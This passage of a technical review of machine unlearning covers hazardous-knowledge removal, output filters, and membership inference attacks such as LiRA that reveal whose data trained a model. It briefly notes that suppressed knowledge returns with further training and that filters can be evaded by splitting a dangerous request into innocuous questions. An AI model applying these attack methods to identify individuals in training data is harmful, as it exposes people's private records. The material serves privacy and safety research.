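whenever α is at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂). Suppose that the unwanted and wanted data have a divergence of 2. Keeping exactly the wanted data gives α = 2 and ε = 0. If the developer will accept ε = 0.1, then √α can be as large as √2 + √0.1, or about 1.73, which makes α about 3. In other words, a small sacrifice can push the data further from the unwanted category than the wanted data already is. Retraining equivalence would forbid this as removing too much, but a safety team might well want it.

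Allouah and colleagues also proved that the best possible predictor for the edited data must do worse on the unwanted category than a specialist would, by at least α minus a correction. The correction measures how far the inputs themselves differ. It can be as large as α, and then the result guarantees no gap. The correction will be large if the unwanted texts stand out mainly by their subject, as many hazardous documents do.

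In the practical part of their work, they found that deleting some examples matters much more than deleting others, and that it helps to start with the unwanted examples that least resemble the wanted data. When they deleted half of the cat pictures in CIFAR-10 this way and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on cats fell by half. They would have had to delete about 1.6 times as many pictures at random to get the same drop.

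Text required more deletion. In a collection of online comments where 8.6% contained profanity, a classifier's ability to catch the profane ones hardly changed until about 80% of them were removed from its training data. At that point, the best rule for choosing which comments to delete lowered the share the classifier caught by nearly 20 percentage points. For the real datasets, Allouah and colleagues put the reduction in deletions at 15% to 50%.

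Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restated the target in terms of statistical tests. The edited data should be easy to tell apart from the unwanted data and hard to tell apart from the wanted data. They proved that, for several simple families of distributions, both random and selective deletion fall short of the best trade-off theoretically possible. Better selection rules may therefore exist, though nobody has shown they would work on a language model's training data.

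Equivalence to retraining has more basic problems as a target for removing hazardous knowledge. Someone first has to identify the unwanted examples, by keywords or with a classifier, and the method won't remove any that this step misses. Halving a model's accuracy would not reassure a safety team. Selective deletion also leaves behind the examples closest to ordinary text, which in biology could include clear explanations of a dangerous technique.

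Averages are a poor measure of risk as well. A single document giving the exact temperature at which the new glue fails would barely change the distribution of the data, but a model could learn the temperature from it. The preservation condition also protects textbooks, including any premises they contain. Distributional unlearning looks better suited to traits spread across many examples, such as a toxic style or a bias, than to particular dangerous facts.

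### Information that is gone from the parameters

A safety team could instead aim to limit what an attacker with full access to the model might get out of it. The hazardous information would have to be absent from the parameters, or so hard to restore that the attacker gains little by starting from this model. Researchers measure this by training the model further and recording how much text or computing power it takes to bring the knowledge back.

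Most current methods do badly on this measure. Barez and colleagues report that supposedly unlearned knowledge often returns after a little further training, sometimes on unrelated text. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters or lets customers fine-tune it. Researchers have designed methods that resist the effects of further training, but Barez and colleagues find that these methods sacrifice a good deal of efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks.

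Requiring that hazardous knowledge be absent from a model is different from requiring that it be hard to restore. If the knowledge is absent, restoring it should take about as much effort as teaching it to a similar model that never had it, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Restoring it can take more effort than that, as it did for the model that Glarou and Jaggi made resistant to learning medicine. Retraining equivalence would rule out their model because it behaves differently from a retrained one under further training, but a safety team has no reason to object to the extra resistance.

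If a model is slow to relearn hazardous knowledge through further training, it is hard to tell why. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be there with something blocking access to it. If it is only blocked, an attacker who found a way around the block could recover all of it at once. A test that shows slow relearning is therefore only as reliable as the testers' efforts to find a faster way to recover the knowledge.

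This target suits arbitrary facts best, such as the temperature in the glue report, because a model cannot deduce them once they are removed. A fact that the model can deduce may be absent in the same sense and still return whenever the model thinks about the problem. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which tends to be localised, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge and are spread throughout the model. They conclude that unlearning is most viable for privacy, where the task is to remove specific, identifiable data, and that it cannot be a complete solution for controlling dangerous capabilities.

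Barez and colleagues also warn that successful unlearning can have side effects. A model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice those flaws in new settings. Removing one hazardous method might lead a model to suggest another. Because such problems appear only when the model is used, they expect developers to revise their unlearning targets repeatedly. Each new round would start from a model that earlier rounds had already damaged.

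### Limits on the whole system

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and control access to it. One filter checks prompts before they reach the model, another checks answers before they reach the user, and the developer can give trusted users more access. Developers usually measure the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of harmless requests that the filters block.

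These controls can take context into account, which is hard to do by changing the parameters. For example, a detailed account of a software flaw is useful to the engineer who has to fix it but dangerous in other hands. Barez and colleagues argue that such knowledge calls for access control. Filters also offer some protection when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt, because they can scan it. If a filter has a gap, the developer can update it without retraining the model.

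The filters' guarantee covers only the system as the developer runs it. It is statistical and depends on the requests that testers tried. Someone could also split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. There is no guarantee for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or for a stolen closed model, because the developer cannot make other people run the filters. The method that lowered the WMDP score to 26.47% by redirecting activations has the same limitation, although its score looks like that of a model that has forgotten the hazardous knowledge.

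### What the targets make of the 45% model

Suppose that the safety team in the multiple-choice example is choosing between three models:

- The original model behind a filter. It scores 25% through the filter and 70% without it.
- A suppressed model. It scores 25%, but 65% after a little further training.
- The retrained model. It scores 45%, and 48% after the same further training.

A team that looks only at test scores would choose the filtered or the suppressed model and reject the retrained one. If it wants the information gone from the parameters, it should prefer the retrained model to the suppressed one. The suppressed model regains 40 points with little effort, so most of its knowledge was still there. The retrained model gains only 3 points, which suggests that it never learned the missing information. It still scores 20 points above guessing because of what it learned from the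 retain set.

All three models would fail the standard of deep unlearning. The original and suppressed models still contain the hazardous facts, and the retrained model may contain premises from which it can deduce them. The team would have to produce a fourth model, scoring between 25% and 45%. How far the score could fall would depend on how many of the 20 points in that range come from deduction or surviving copies of the facts, rather than from good guesses based on similar material. The team would also have to report how much knowledge of ordinary science the model lost.

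Distributional unlearning doesn't require a particular score. The retrained model, which scores 45%, is acceptable if deleting every hazardous document the developer found satisfies the two conditions. A model that scores 60% could also be acceptable if deleting only the most distinctive documents satisfies them. Limits on the whole system would allow the original model, which scores 70%, as long as the developer keeps control of it and the filter works.

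The choice therefore depends a good deal on how the developer will release the model. For a closed model, a well-tested filter may reduce the risk more than any change to the parameters, and it leaves useful knowledge available to people who need it. For an open-weight model, users can remove the filter on the first day, and a test score lowered by suppression may not stay low much longer. The developer should probably focus first on removing the hazardous knowledge from the parameters of an open-weight model. It could also remove the premises behind a particular deduction if that deduction is worrying enough to justify the extra step.

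A retrained model is still a useful comparison for a team that would never accept 45% as its goal, because it shows how much of the original model's score came from the hazardous documents. If nearly all of it did, the team could concentrate on finding and removing those documents. If most of it came from the retain set, a better list of hazardous documents would help little, and the team would need filters or deep unlearning.

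The retrained model also helps the team interpret the results of further training. An unlearned model that rises from 25% to 65% is probably not learning the subject for the first time, because the retrained model gained only 3 points from the same material. If an unlearned model scores 25% where the retrained one scores 45%, something other than the loss of the documents must account for the difference. The team can then investigate whether unlearning removed the premises or only suppressed the knowledge.

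Few teams could afford to retrain a frontier model for these comparisons. Yoon and colleagues suggest stand-ins, such as a smaller model retrained without the data or a version of the model saved before it was trained on the data. A small stand-in is likely to underestimate how much a large model can infer, as the experiment on protein models suggests. If a small model scores 30% without the hazardous documents, a frontier model also trained without them might score higher.

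## How much trace does a single training example leave?

In privacy cases, the data to be removed may be a single person's record, and retraining without it may barely change the model. Researchers have measured the effect of one example by comparing how well a model predicts that example with and without training on it, and by testing whether an outsider can tell that it was in the training data.

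### Measuring the effect of one example

An example's memorisation score is how much more often a model gets it right when it was in the training data. For an example i with input x and label y, and a training set D, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D answers y for x] − Pr[a model trained on D without i answers y for x]

The probabilities are over repeated training runs.

Suppose a photo collection includes an ordinary picture of a cat. Models trained with it label it correctly 98% of the time, and models trained without it do so 97% of the time, because they learn the same thing from thousands of other cat pictures. The picture's score is the difference, 0.01. The collection also includes a picture of a fox that someone labelled "dog". An answer counts as correct if it matches the label, even when the label is wrong. Models trained with the fox picture answer "dog" 95% of the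 time, compared with 10% for models trained without it, so its score is 0.85. Retraining without the fox picture would usually change the model's answer for it, whereas removing the cat picture would change almost nothing.

A memorisation score measures a training example's influence on itself. The same subtraction gives its influence on a different example. If adding one photo of a hairless cat to the training set raises the share of models that recognise a photo of another hairless cat from 40% to 65%, the first photo has an influence of 0.25 on the second.

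The score only measures changes in the model's answer, so an example with a low score may still have left a trace. A model might label the ordinary cat correctly with or without training on the picture, but give that label a probability of 99.9% with it and 99% without it, a difference that someone who can see the probabilities might notice.

### Guessing who was in the data

Membership inference relies on models' tendency to predict their training examples slightly better than similar examples they weren't trained on. The simplest attack classifies an example as training data whenever the model predicts it well. This often fails because some examples are easy for any model to predict. Stronger attacks account for this by comparing the model's predictions with those of reference models.

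The best-known of these is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). The attacker trains many reference models, some with the example and some without, and records how well each one predicts the example. The attacker then checks which group's spread of values better fits the value from the target model, and by how much. The reference models trained without the example are effectively retrained models, so LiRA tests how far a model is from retraining equivalence, one example at a time.

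Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers were wrong to score attacks by their average accuracy. Imagine 1,000 patients whose records trained a medical model and 1,000 people whose records did not. One attack classifies about 60% of these people correctly, but none with certainty. A second attack identifies 100 of the patients without a mistake and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is right only 52.5% of the time. Its average accuracy is lower, but it reveals with certainty that those 100 patients' records were used in training.

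"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" proposed judging an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members it catches) when its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members) is very low, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and the paper's own attack, LiRA, did about ten times better. Researchers still often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like average accuracy, AUC can be close to 0.5 even when the attack confidently identifies a few people as members.

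### Limiting the trace in advance

Differential privacy limits the trace an example leaves before anyone asks for a deletion. It uses the same two inequalities as (ε, δ)-unlearning, but compares training on everyone's data with training on the same data minus any one person's. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps how much each example can change the parameters at each training step and adds random noise to mask its remaining influence.

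If S, the set of possible models in those inequalities, contains the models for which an attack answers "member", they limit that attack:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 0.1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 1.1% of members. With ε = 3, the limit rises to about 20%. When ε is small, a single deletion request requires little or no change to the model, because the existing model already satisfies the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning for that person. The guarantee weakens as requests accumulate. For 100 people at once, an ε of 0.1 becomes 10, which raises the multiplier e^ε in the bound from about 1.1 to about 22,000.

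The protection also limits what a model can learn from useful examples. At ε = 0.1, a model trained on the mislabelled fox could answer "dog" at most about 11% of the time, up from 10% without it. That helps when the label is wrong, but the same limit applies to a correctly labelled picture of a rare animal that nothing else in the data resembles. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, warn that techniques which limit memorisation reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, say that DP-SGD is hard to scale up while keeping a model's performance high. For a model trained without such a guarantee, researchers have to measure the size of the trace.

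### How much do image classifiers memorise?

CIFAR-100 contains 50,000 small training pictures in a hundred classes. Measuring memorisation directly, by retraining without each picture in turn, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the pictures. Each picture was in the training data of about 2,800 models and missing from about 1,200, so they could use the same models to estimate memorisation for every picture.

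In CIFAR-100, 18,099 pictures, or 36%, scored above 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. Memorisation mattered much less in MNIST, whose handwritten digits mostly look alike. Pictures with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. By this measure, about two thirds of the pictures in the two harder collections left only a modest trace. The true share leaving a modest trace may be somewhat higher, because a model trained on 70% of the data has fewer similar pictures to learn from and so may depend more on each one.

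Some of the memorised pictures also helped the models recognise pictures they hadn't trained on. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which one memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on one test picture. When they retrained without the training pictures in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test pictures fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from those test pictures. Deleting one unusual picture can therefore change how a model classifies another, even if its average accuracy barely changes.

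Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, used memorisation scores to explain why some deletions are easy. They built forget sets of 3,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, choosing pictures with the lowest scores, the highest scores, or scores closest to 0.5. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and new pictures.

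For the pictures with the lowest scores, the original model already came close to the retrained one, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that doing nothing might be acceptable. For those with the highest scores, it was a very poor match. On the low-scoring pictures, methods that teach the model wrong labels removed too much, pushing accuracy below the retrained model's. The best overall result on CIFAR-10 came from leaving the low-scoring pictures alone and applying a different method to each of the other two groups.

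Zhao and colleagues also say that the vast majority of examples have low scores. That seems overstated for CIFAR-100, where more than a third scored above 0.25. Their main measure averages accuracy over thousands of pictures, so it could miss a few that a strong attack would identify.

### How many pictures can a developer leave out?

Kleiman and colleagues looked for examples that a model could do without. They compared three ways to estimate influence without retraining for every example:

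- The *Hessian approximation* estimates how the model's errors would change if an example counted for slightly less in training. It uses the example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters, together with the curvature of the error around the trained model.
- *LESS* compares compressed versions of the examples' gradients, which makes it practical for larger models.
- *Lowest Gradients* picks examples whose gradients become small early in training and stay small. It costs almost nothing if the developer records gradients during training.

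They retrained a model without the examples that had the lowest estimated influence and checked whether it could still label them. On CIFAR-10, they report that the best method, LESS, could leave out about 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures (10%) with negligible loss of accuracy. All the methods could leave out about 2,000 (4%) before accuracy on the missing pictures fell quickly. On SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about short articles, LESS could leave out about 8,000.

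The pictures that could be removed with the least effect on a model were mostly of planes, cars, ships and trucks. Fewer were of cats, deer and horses, which are harder to tell apart.

These figures probably understate how many pictures leave little trace individually, because Kleiman and colleagues removed thousands at once. If two pictures are near-duplicates, removing either one can leave a model's answers unchanged, but removing both may change them. However, a model that can still label a removed picture may be less confident about it than a model that trained on it, and a membership attack can use that difference.

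One study used simple membership attacks to test leading unlearning methods from a 2023 competition. The researchers applied the methods to a whole forget set, then to the same set without its low-influence examples, counting up to 60% of the training data as low-influence. On CIFAR-10, the attacks were right between 46% and 52% of the time in both cases.

These results don't show that 60% of the pictures left no trace. Attacks that do no better than guessing, even on average, can't show much about individual pictures. The unlearning methods also altered the whole model, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise, which could have weakened the traces of the skipped pictures too.

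### Language models that read a text once

A large language model is trained on far more examples than an image classifier, often using each one only once during its original training, so one would expect each example to leave a weaker trace. Testing this properly with LiRA requires training many language models. For *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on web text.

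For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It was highest for the 85-million-parameter model and lowest for the 489-million-parameter model, but there was no simple trend with size. Repeating the data made attacks easier. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.620 with one pass over the data to 0.744 with two passes over half as much data, which kept the total amount of training text the same.

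Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the attack's verdict on a particular example was reliable. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so examples, changing only their order, and attacked every copy. The AUC was always close to 0.752, but verdicts on individual examples were much less stable. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on about 18% of the training examples were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the attack identifying each of those examples in roughly half of the models.

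Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct guess about an example isn't reliable evidence of membership if the attack labels that example a member in only about half of the models. This gives the people concerned limited reassurance. Such an example does leave a trace on average, since only about 0.03% of non-members got verdicts split this evenly. But an attacker has only one model to study and can't tell whether it is among the half in which the attack detects the example.

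An attack can also reveal that a text was in the training data without recovering anything from it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. Given the first 50 tokens of each, the model's chance of producing the next 50 word for word was at most 0.67% and usually effectively zero. This may be harmless for a news article, but membership could reveal a patient's diagnosis if the text is a record from a clinic that treats only one disease.

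### A close match to retraining

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement on a working language model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and its order. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the text with their own documents.

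They had paired these documents by source, length and difficulty, making 7,814 pairs, and included one document from each pair at random. The institute's original model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, is very nearly the model that retraining without them would produce. Their main results cover the 4,832 pairs of real documents that were new to the model and used only once in its training.

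Training once on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85.4% of pairs, the included document gained more than its excluded partner, so most documents probably left a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that they rarely revealed which ones had been included. With the original model as a reference, the AUC was 0.767, but the main attack identified only 3.8% of included documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A variant that allowed for the noise in each document's score identified 8.8%.

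Even these figures make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice, because they don't account for how rare members are among the documents an attacker might check. If half of the candidates had been in the training data, 79% of those the main attack flagged would be real members, but if only 0.2% had been, fewer than 1% would.

No real attacker would have the original model as a reference, but a model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Attacks without a reference did little better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.566. Whether a trace is detectable depends on what the attacker has as well as on the model, so a claim that an example left "no detectable trace" means little unless we know which attack was tried.

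Training on similar documents can leave misleading traces. After Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a model's training data, the model also assigned higher probability to papers they hadn't inserted, because it had been trained on others like them. This effect was larger than the effect of including a particular paper. An attacker who doesn't allow for it could mistake a paper that resembles the training data for one that was in it.

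Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training. The effects of later documents had less time to fade but started smaller, because the model was learning more slowly by then, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Teaching the model to follow instructions afterwards, with the institute's full recipe, left 89% of the average effect in place.

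A strong attack would therefore probably fail to identify most ordinary texts that appeared only once in a language model's pretraining data, even though those texts had some effect on the model. The evidence covers only models of up to about a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to attack when the amount of data stayed fixed, but frontier developers also use much more data, so the net effect is unclear.

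### Fine-tuned models reveal more

Fine-tuning typically uses much less data than pretraining, often in several passes, and the data may be more sensitive, such as a company's emails or customer records. An attacker may also have an excellent reference model, namely the public model the developer started from. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compares the two models' predictions. Any difference comes from the fine-tuning, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

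*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its own attack, compared with about 0.6 for attacks without a reference. On one dataset, the attack identified 19.8% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%, about twice as many as the best earlier method. On another, it identified 2.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack missed most training examples at these settings, but an AUC of 0.826 means that the typical example left a fairly clear mark, so it isn't safe to assume that a single record made no difference to a fine-tuned model.

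### Who is exposed?

The most obvious group of people whose examples leave a large trace are those whose data looks unlike everyone else's. In an image classifier, the equivalent is an atypical picture that the model can label only by memorising it. These people can have the most to gain from privacy protection, but a model trained with differential privacy may also work worst for them.

Repeated text is easier to detect as training data, which exposes people whose text appears in many places. For scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues found that the share of training-set members identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one appearance in training to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The exact figures are uncertain because they had only about 100 pairs for each level of repetition, but the upward trend is clear. A person's public biography, copied across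 dozens of websites, could leave a much stronger trace than their one comment on a forum.

Attacks can also identify some single comments. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, their main attack identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers. They describe the identified posts as short and formulaic. But Hayes and colleagues found that longer examples were easier to identify in their web text, so length alone is a poor guide to which examples are at risk.

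A person with many documents in the data is easier to detect than any one of the documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time. With the institute's earlier public checkpoint as the reference model, it would take 87 pairs. An attacker would need a good reference model, and similar documents that were not in the data, to detect a blogger or a frequent forum user this way.

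Running one attack does not give a developer a reliable list of the exposed people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that such lists changed considerably from run to run at very low false-positive rates, although the overall ranking of examples stayed informative. It also found that standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. A developer could use the ranking to decide which deletion requests need the most care, but a person's absence from the top of one list is weak evidence that the model holds no trace of their data.

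## If a trace cannot be detected, is unlearning unnecessary?

Suppose a developer tests a model for traces of one person's record and finds none. The person then asks the developer to delete the record. The developer erases it from its files, so no future model will train on it. The developer still has to decide whether to change the existing model.

The argument for leaving the model alone is that unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence, and here there seems to be none to remove. Changing the model costs money and may damage it, and the person gains nothing if the model behaves the same way afterwards. In discussing differential privacy, Kleiman and colleagues likewise say that unlearning an example is unnecessary if an attacker cannot tell whether the model trained on it.

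This is consistent with retraining equivalence, which specifies the model the developer must end up with but doesn't require any work to get there. If the unlearning procedure U returns the model unchanged, the (ε, δ) inequalities compare A(D), training on everything, with A(R), training without the record. If the record changed nothing, the two distributions are the same, and doing nothing satisfies even the exact definition. Ginart and colleagues' clustering algorithm already leaves the clusters unchanged whenever a check shows that retraining would too.

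A developer that never unlearned anything would not meet Triantafillou and colleagues' version of the definition, because the inequalities have to hold for any dataset and any forget set, including one with a heavily memorised example. A developer could meet it by doing nothing when a record has negligible influence and retraining otherwise, as long as it can tell which case it is in. The dispute is therefore less about the standard than about how the developer can tell, what it should do when unsure, and what it can prove to others.

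### Skipping the least influential examples

Kleiman and colleagues turned the argument into a procedure. They estimate the influence of every training example and pick out the lowest-scoring share. They then drop those examples from both the forget set and the retain set, and run an existing unlearning method on what is left. Dropping examples from the retain set saves time because many methods train the model further on that set. These are their running times with the method that won the 2023 unlearning competition:

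| Data to remove | Examples skipped | Full run | Shortened run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 forget set | Forget set only | 60.7 s | 53.6 s | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 forget set | Both sets | 60.7 s | 29.6 s | 51% |
| Whole CIFAR-10 classes | Forget set only | 144.5 s | 124.3 s | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 subclasses | Forget set only | 72.6 s | 70.0 s | 3.5% |
| Yahoo Answers questions | Forget set only | 2,474 s | 2,420 s | 2% |

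Most of the 51% saving comes from skipping examples in the retain set, which nobody had asked to delete. Skipping low-influence examples in the forget set saved only 2% to 14%.

In Kleiman and colleagues' privacy tests on CIFAR-10, most membership attacks did about as well as guessing, with or without skipping. But one attack distinguished the forgotten pictures from pictures the model had never seen about 96% of the time in both cases. It combined all the available measurements in a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees. Skipping had not made the forgotten pictures easier to detect, but the full method may not have hidden them either. Some of the attack's accuracy could also come from differences between the two sets of pictures that are unrelated to training. Running the same attack on a retrained model would have helped to settle this.

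The competition's own metric measures how easily someone could distinguish a group of unlearned models from a group of retrained ones, one forgotten example at a time. The full method scored 0.019 and the version with skipping scored 0.021, a difference within the margin of error.

Although the experiments skipped up to 60% of the data, Kleiman and colleagues recommend starting with only the lowest 4% and watching for damage while increasing the share. CIFAR-100 tolerated less skipping than CIFAR-10 because it has fewer pictures per class, so each one matters more.

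### A stronger test might find the trace

When a developer reports finding no trace, it means a particular test did not detect one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then applied each of several unlearning methods to forget sets of 200 pictures, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method.

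The researchers compared two attacks. The first, a common type in unlearning research, applies one rule to every picture. The second adapts LiRA and makes a separate rule for each picture by comparing models that unlearned it with models that never trained on it. Against the two best unlearning methods, the first attack was right less than 55% of the time. The second beat guessing by two to three times as much as the first did.

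The difference was also large for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 made-up ones, including private details such as a person's salary. They then tried to remove the made-up examples by training the model further on the rest. The per-example attack stayed above 80% accuracy on everything except strings of random characters.

These results are about models that have been through unlearning, whereas a developer who skips a request leaves the model unchanged. On the original image classifiers, before unlearning, the two attacks performed about equally well, and both were right more than 78% of the time. But those classifiers had trained on only 25,000 pictures and labelled just 73% of new ones correctly, so they probably relied heavily on memorisation, leaving traces that even a crude test could find. A better test is likely to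 matter more when the trace is faint.

Access to the parameters might also help an attacker. In theory, the best attack would compare how probable the model's parameters are if it was trained with the example and if it was trained without it. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so LiRA instead uses a single number, the probability the model gives to the example's correct label. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try other measurements and keep trying for years, although it is unclear how much more the parameters would reveal.

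A developer could argue that only realistic attacks matter, and that the strongest attacks need reference models that few attackers could build. This is a reasonable defence for a closed model, because the developer can test again when a better attack appears and retrain if necessary. It is weaker for published parameters, which the developer cannot take back. Differential privacy is a much better reason to skip unlearning than a failed attack, because it limits what any test can detect, including tests of the parameters.

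### Averages hide the people who are exposed

A developer might find that an attack is right only 51% of the time across everyone who has asked for deletion, and decide to skip every request. But 51% is an average, and the attack could still identify a few of those people with confidence.

Hayes and colleagues compared the attack's confidence about each picture before and after unlearning. Most unlearning methods lowered it for a large share of the forgotten pictures, but every method raised it for some. One reason is that a method usually stops unlearning the whole forget set at the same point, although examples lose their traces at different speeds. For the random strings in the language model, the attack's accuracy fell until the second pass of unlearning, then returned to its starting level by the tenth. By then, the model gave the strings such low probabilities that they stood out from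 strings it had never been trained on.

The researchers tried to prevent this by dropping each string from unlearning once its probability had fallen to the level in models never trained on it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probabilities of the dropped ones.

These findings are a good reason to test each person's data individually, but they also support leaving some examples alone. Unlearning should stop once an example has no trace in the model, so an example that starts without one doesn't need unlearning, and processing it anyway may create a trace. If the developer has tested that example well, skipping it may leave the model closer to a retrained one than unlearning it would.

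### Small effects add up

A guarantee about one record weakens each time the developer relies on it to skip another request. Take the differential privacy bound with ε = 0.1, ignore δ, and let S be the set of models that can complete a certain person's address. Training with one extra record can make a model in S at most e^0.1 times as likely, or about 1.1 times. A second record can multiply the probability by up to 1.1 again, and so on. After 50 skipped requests, the limit is

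(e^0.1)^50 = e^5 ≈ 148

If retraining without all 50 records would produce a model in S 0.5% of the time, then under the bound, training with them could produce one up to 74% of the time.

This is a worst case because every record would have to push the model towards S as hard as the guarantee permits. The records of 50 unrelated people would mostly push it in different directions. Related records are more worrying, since Banaei and colleagues found that a whole collection was much easier to detect than any one document in it.

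Testing records one at a time can go wrong even if removing any single record has no effect. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes a simplified model in which the population consists of groups whose members share the same correct label. The best learner memorises the label of each group it has seen and guesses for the rest. Suppose that 50 members of one group are in the training data. Each record has zero influence, because the other 49 have the same label. If all 50 members ask for deletion, a retrained model can only guess the group's label. A developer who tested each request against the original data would skip all 50 and keep a model that has memorised the label, although no remaining record supports it.

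Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and limit their analysis to examples that act independently. Their theoretical argument adds up the influences of individual examples. It covers only forget sets that are a small fraction of the training data, and it assumes that the training problem is convex, which is not true for neural networks.

The remedy is to test each new request together with all the requests the developer has already skipped. With a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per person, a developer willing to accept a total ε of 1 could skip ten requests before it had to retrain, which is not many for a company that receives thousands.

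### Removing some people's data can expose others

A record that is hard to detect may become easier to detect after other people's data is removed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 classifiers to measure how easily LiRA could identify each training picture in CIFAR-10. They then removed the 5,000 pictures that were easiest to identify and trained new models on the remaining 45,000.

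At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA originally caught 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer ones. After the more exposed pictures were removed, the figure for those 45,000 rose to 0.6%, so a picture's risk does not depend only on the picture itself. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, because removing the most exposed layer reveals another one underneath.

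This seems to happen because an unusual picture is harder to detect when the training data contains others like it. If the data contains two photos of hairless cats, a model can recognise either one partly by learning from the other, so its answer reveals less about whether it trained on both. Once one photo is removed, the model's answer on the other depends more on having trained on it. Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. Adding 5,000 mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-100 didn't make the newly exposed pictures harder to detect again, probably because the added pictures were too different from them.

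A picture is hidden mostly by a few close neighbours. For ten of the most affected pictures, removing just 25 well-chosen neighbours produced more than half of the increase from removing all 5,000. Some very safe pictures were affected too. For ten that LiRA could identify only about 51% of the time, removing 25 chosen pictures for each raised LiRA's accuracy to 57% on average and to 61% in the worst cases.

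Carlini and colleagues conclude that developers should not use membership attacks to decide which deletion requests they can ignore, since a record that an attack cannot detect now may become detectable after other people's records are removed. They also suggest that an attacker could request deletions to expose someone else, though the attacker would need to control the right records.

The reply depends on what the developer does with the skipped record. If it keeps the record in its training files, the next model will train on it without its neighbours, and the onion effect could expose the person who asked to be removed. If it erases the record immediately, as in the opening example, the next retrained model will not contain it. Until then, some risk remains if the developer uses an approximate method to remove the neighbours from the existing model, so it would have to retest the skipped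 record after each removal. People whose records stay in the data have no such protection, and matching a retrained model would not help them, since the models in this experiment were themselves retrained.

Approximate unlearning can also expose the people whose data remains. Hayes and colleagues found that the two unlearning methods that did best in their tests made more than half of the pictures in the retain set easier to identify. Another method did so for nearly 70%. They think this is perhaps to be expected, because many methods train the model further on the retain set and may make it overfit. This is a reason to skip unlearning requests where it is safe, since each run can expose people who made no request.

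### Deletion requests are not random

Researchers often test unlearning on a randomly chosen forget set. Most examples in such a set are ordinary and have many similar ones still in the retain set, which makes skipping unlearning look safer than it might be in practice. Real unlearning requests are not random, because they depend on who people are, what they have noticed about the model, and whom they talk to.

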